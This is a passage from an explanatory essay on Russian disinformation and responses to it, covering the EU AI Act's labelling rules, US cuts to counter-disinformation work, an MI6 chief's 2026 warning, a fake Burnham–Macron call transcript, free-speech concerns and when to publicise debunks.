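The EU's AI Act instead places duties on the makers and users of AI. Companies that offer generators must add machine-readable marks to the output, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The law set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but EU negotiators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, so it is too early to judge the results. Anonymous contractors in Moscow will presumably ignore the duty to disclose. The Act also does not directly oblige social media platforms to show a label, the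 step that failed in the tests by Indicator and The Washington Post.

Coordination has become harder because the United States has withdrawn from much of it. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. That December it imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four European campaigners against disinformation and online hatred. McManus recommends stronger coordination between allies, but the United States, the largest ally, regards part of the European response as censorship, and investment in technology cannot remove that obstacle.

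### The MI6 warning

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke at a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026. She told the audience to expect more "cognitive warfare" as Russia "dramatically increases its misinformation budget" and AI makes it possible to tailor manipulation to individuals on a large scale, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026).

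Metreweli's (2026) explanation resembles McManus's. In the official text, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she describes Russia as "frustrated on the frontline" and says it has responded by attacking civilians and trying to deter Ukraine's supporters. An intelligence chief may have evidence that she can't publish, so her statement deserves some weight. But the sentence about the budget gives no amount or source, and a bigger budget doesn't guarantee a bigger effect. The Social Design Agency, for example, has had plenty of money for campaigns that hardly anyone clicked on.

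Metreweli's example was a supposed transcript of a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Emmanuel Macron, in which both said they wanted the war to continue. Meanwhile in Ukraine reports that the Guardian traced it to an anonymous Japanese-language post of 1 December, which Russian state media then spread. Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors over the transcript. On 4 December the two governments jointly denied that the call had taken place.

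No evidence has emerged that anyone used AI to write the transcript, and a person could have typed it in half an hour. A deepfake detector would not have helped. The two governments knew whether their leaders had spoken and answered together within three days, a modest success for coordination. Their denial won't convince people who already distrust both governments, but nobody has produced a recording or any other evidence that the call happened.

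### Could these measures restrict free speech?

Many people object that a government with the power to fight disinformation will use it against its critics. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave this reason for closing the State Department's counter-disinformation office, which he accused of helping to silence Americans. Social media companies have also made serious mistakes. Ivanov mentions that Facebook suppressed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and that Twitter restricted a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Both companies later reversed these decisions.

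Ivanov replies that governments should not decide "ordinary political truth", and asks for independent oversight, published criteria, records of each decision, scrutiny by Parliament and a right of appeal. These safeguards are sensible, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is where to draw the clear line she wants between threats to national security and legitimate disagreement. A German who says that Ukraine can't win could fall on either side, depending on who draws the line.

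Acting against deceptive conduct is safer than acting against opinions. A court doesn't have to decide whether Germany should arm Ukraine to establish that someone copied *Der Spiegel*'s website, faked a professor's voice or took money from a sanctioned agency. This approach would not stop people who sincerely repeat Russian stories, but a democracy should probably accept that.

Automatic labels also need an appeal process because they produce so many false alarms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform wrongly labels their own work as AI-generated. If a Ukrainian films a real missile strike and the video gets an AI label, viewers are likely to distrust it before they watch it. Russia could then cite the label as proof that the strike never happened, and the remedy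 itself would have created a liar's dividend.

### Does publicity help the operators?

The other common objection is that exposing a weak operation gives it the audience it failed to attract, and that alarmed coverage helps Russian contractors justify their budgets.

Refutations added very little to the audience for the Dubai apartment story, and the people who read them also learned that it was false. It is more plausible that refutations help the contractors' budgets, because officials in Moscow may be impressed by a headline in a British newspaper whatever it says.

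Researchers can reduce the problem by waiting until a story has spread before responding publicly. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed a "breakout scale" in 2020 that can help them decide when to respond. The lowest level is for material that stays in one community on one platform. Stories move up the scale as they cross platforms and reach the mainstream media or celebrities, and the highest level is for those that lead to a change of policy or a risk of violence. Most Doppelganger articles would stay near the bottom, and analysts could report them privately to the platforms. The yacht story deserved a public answer once members of Congress were repeating it.

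The way journalists report a fake also matters. They can give the real number of viewers if they know it, and say when the view count seems inflated. When they explain how investigators disproved a story, they can avoid embedding the video or putting the false claim in the headline.
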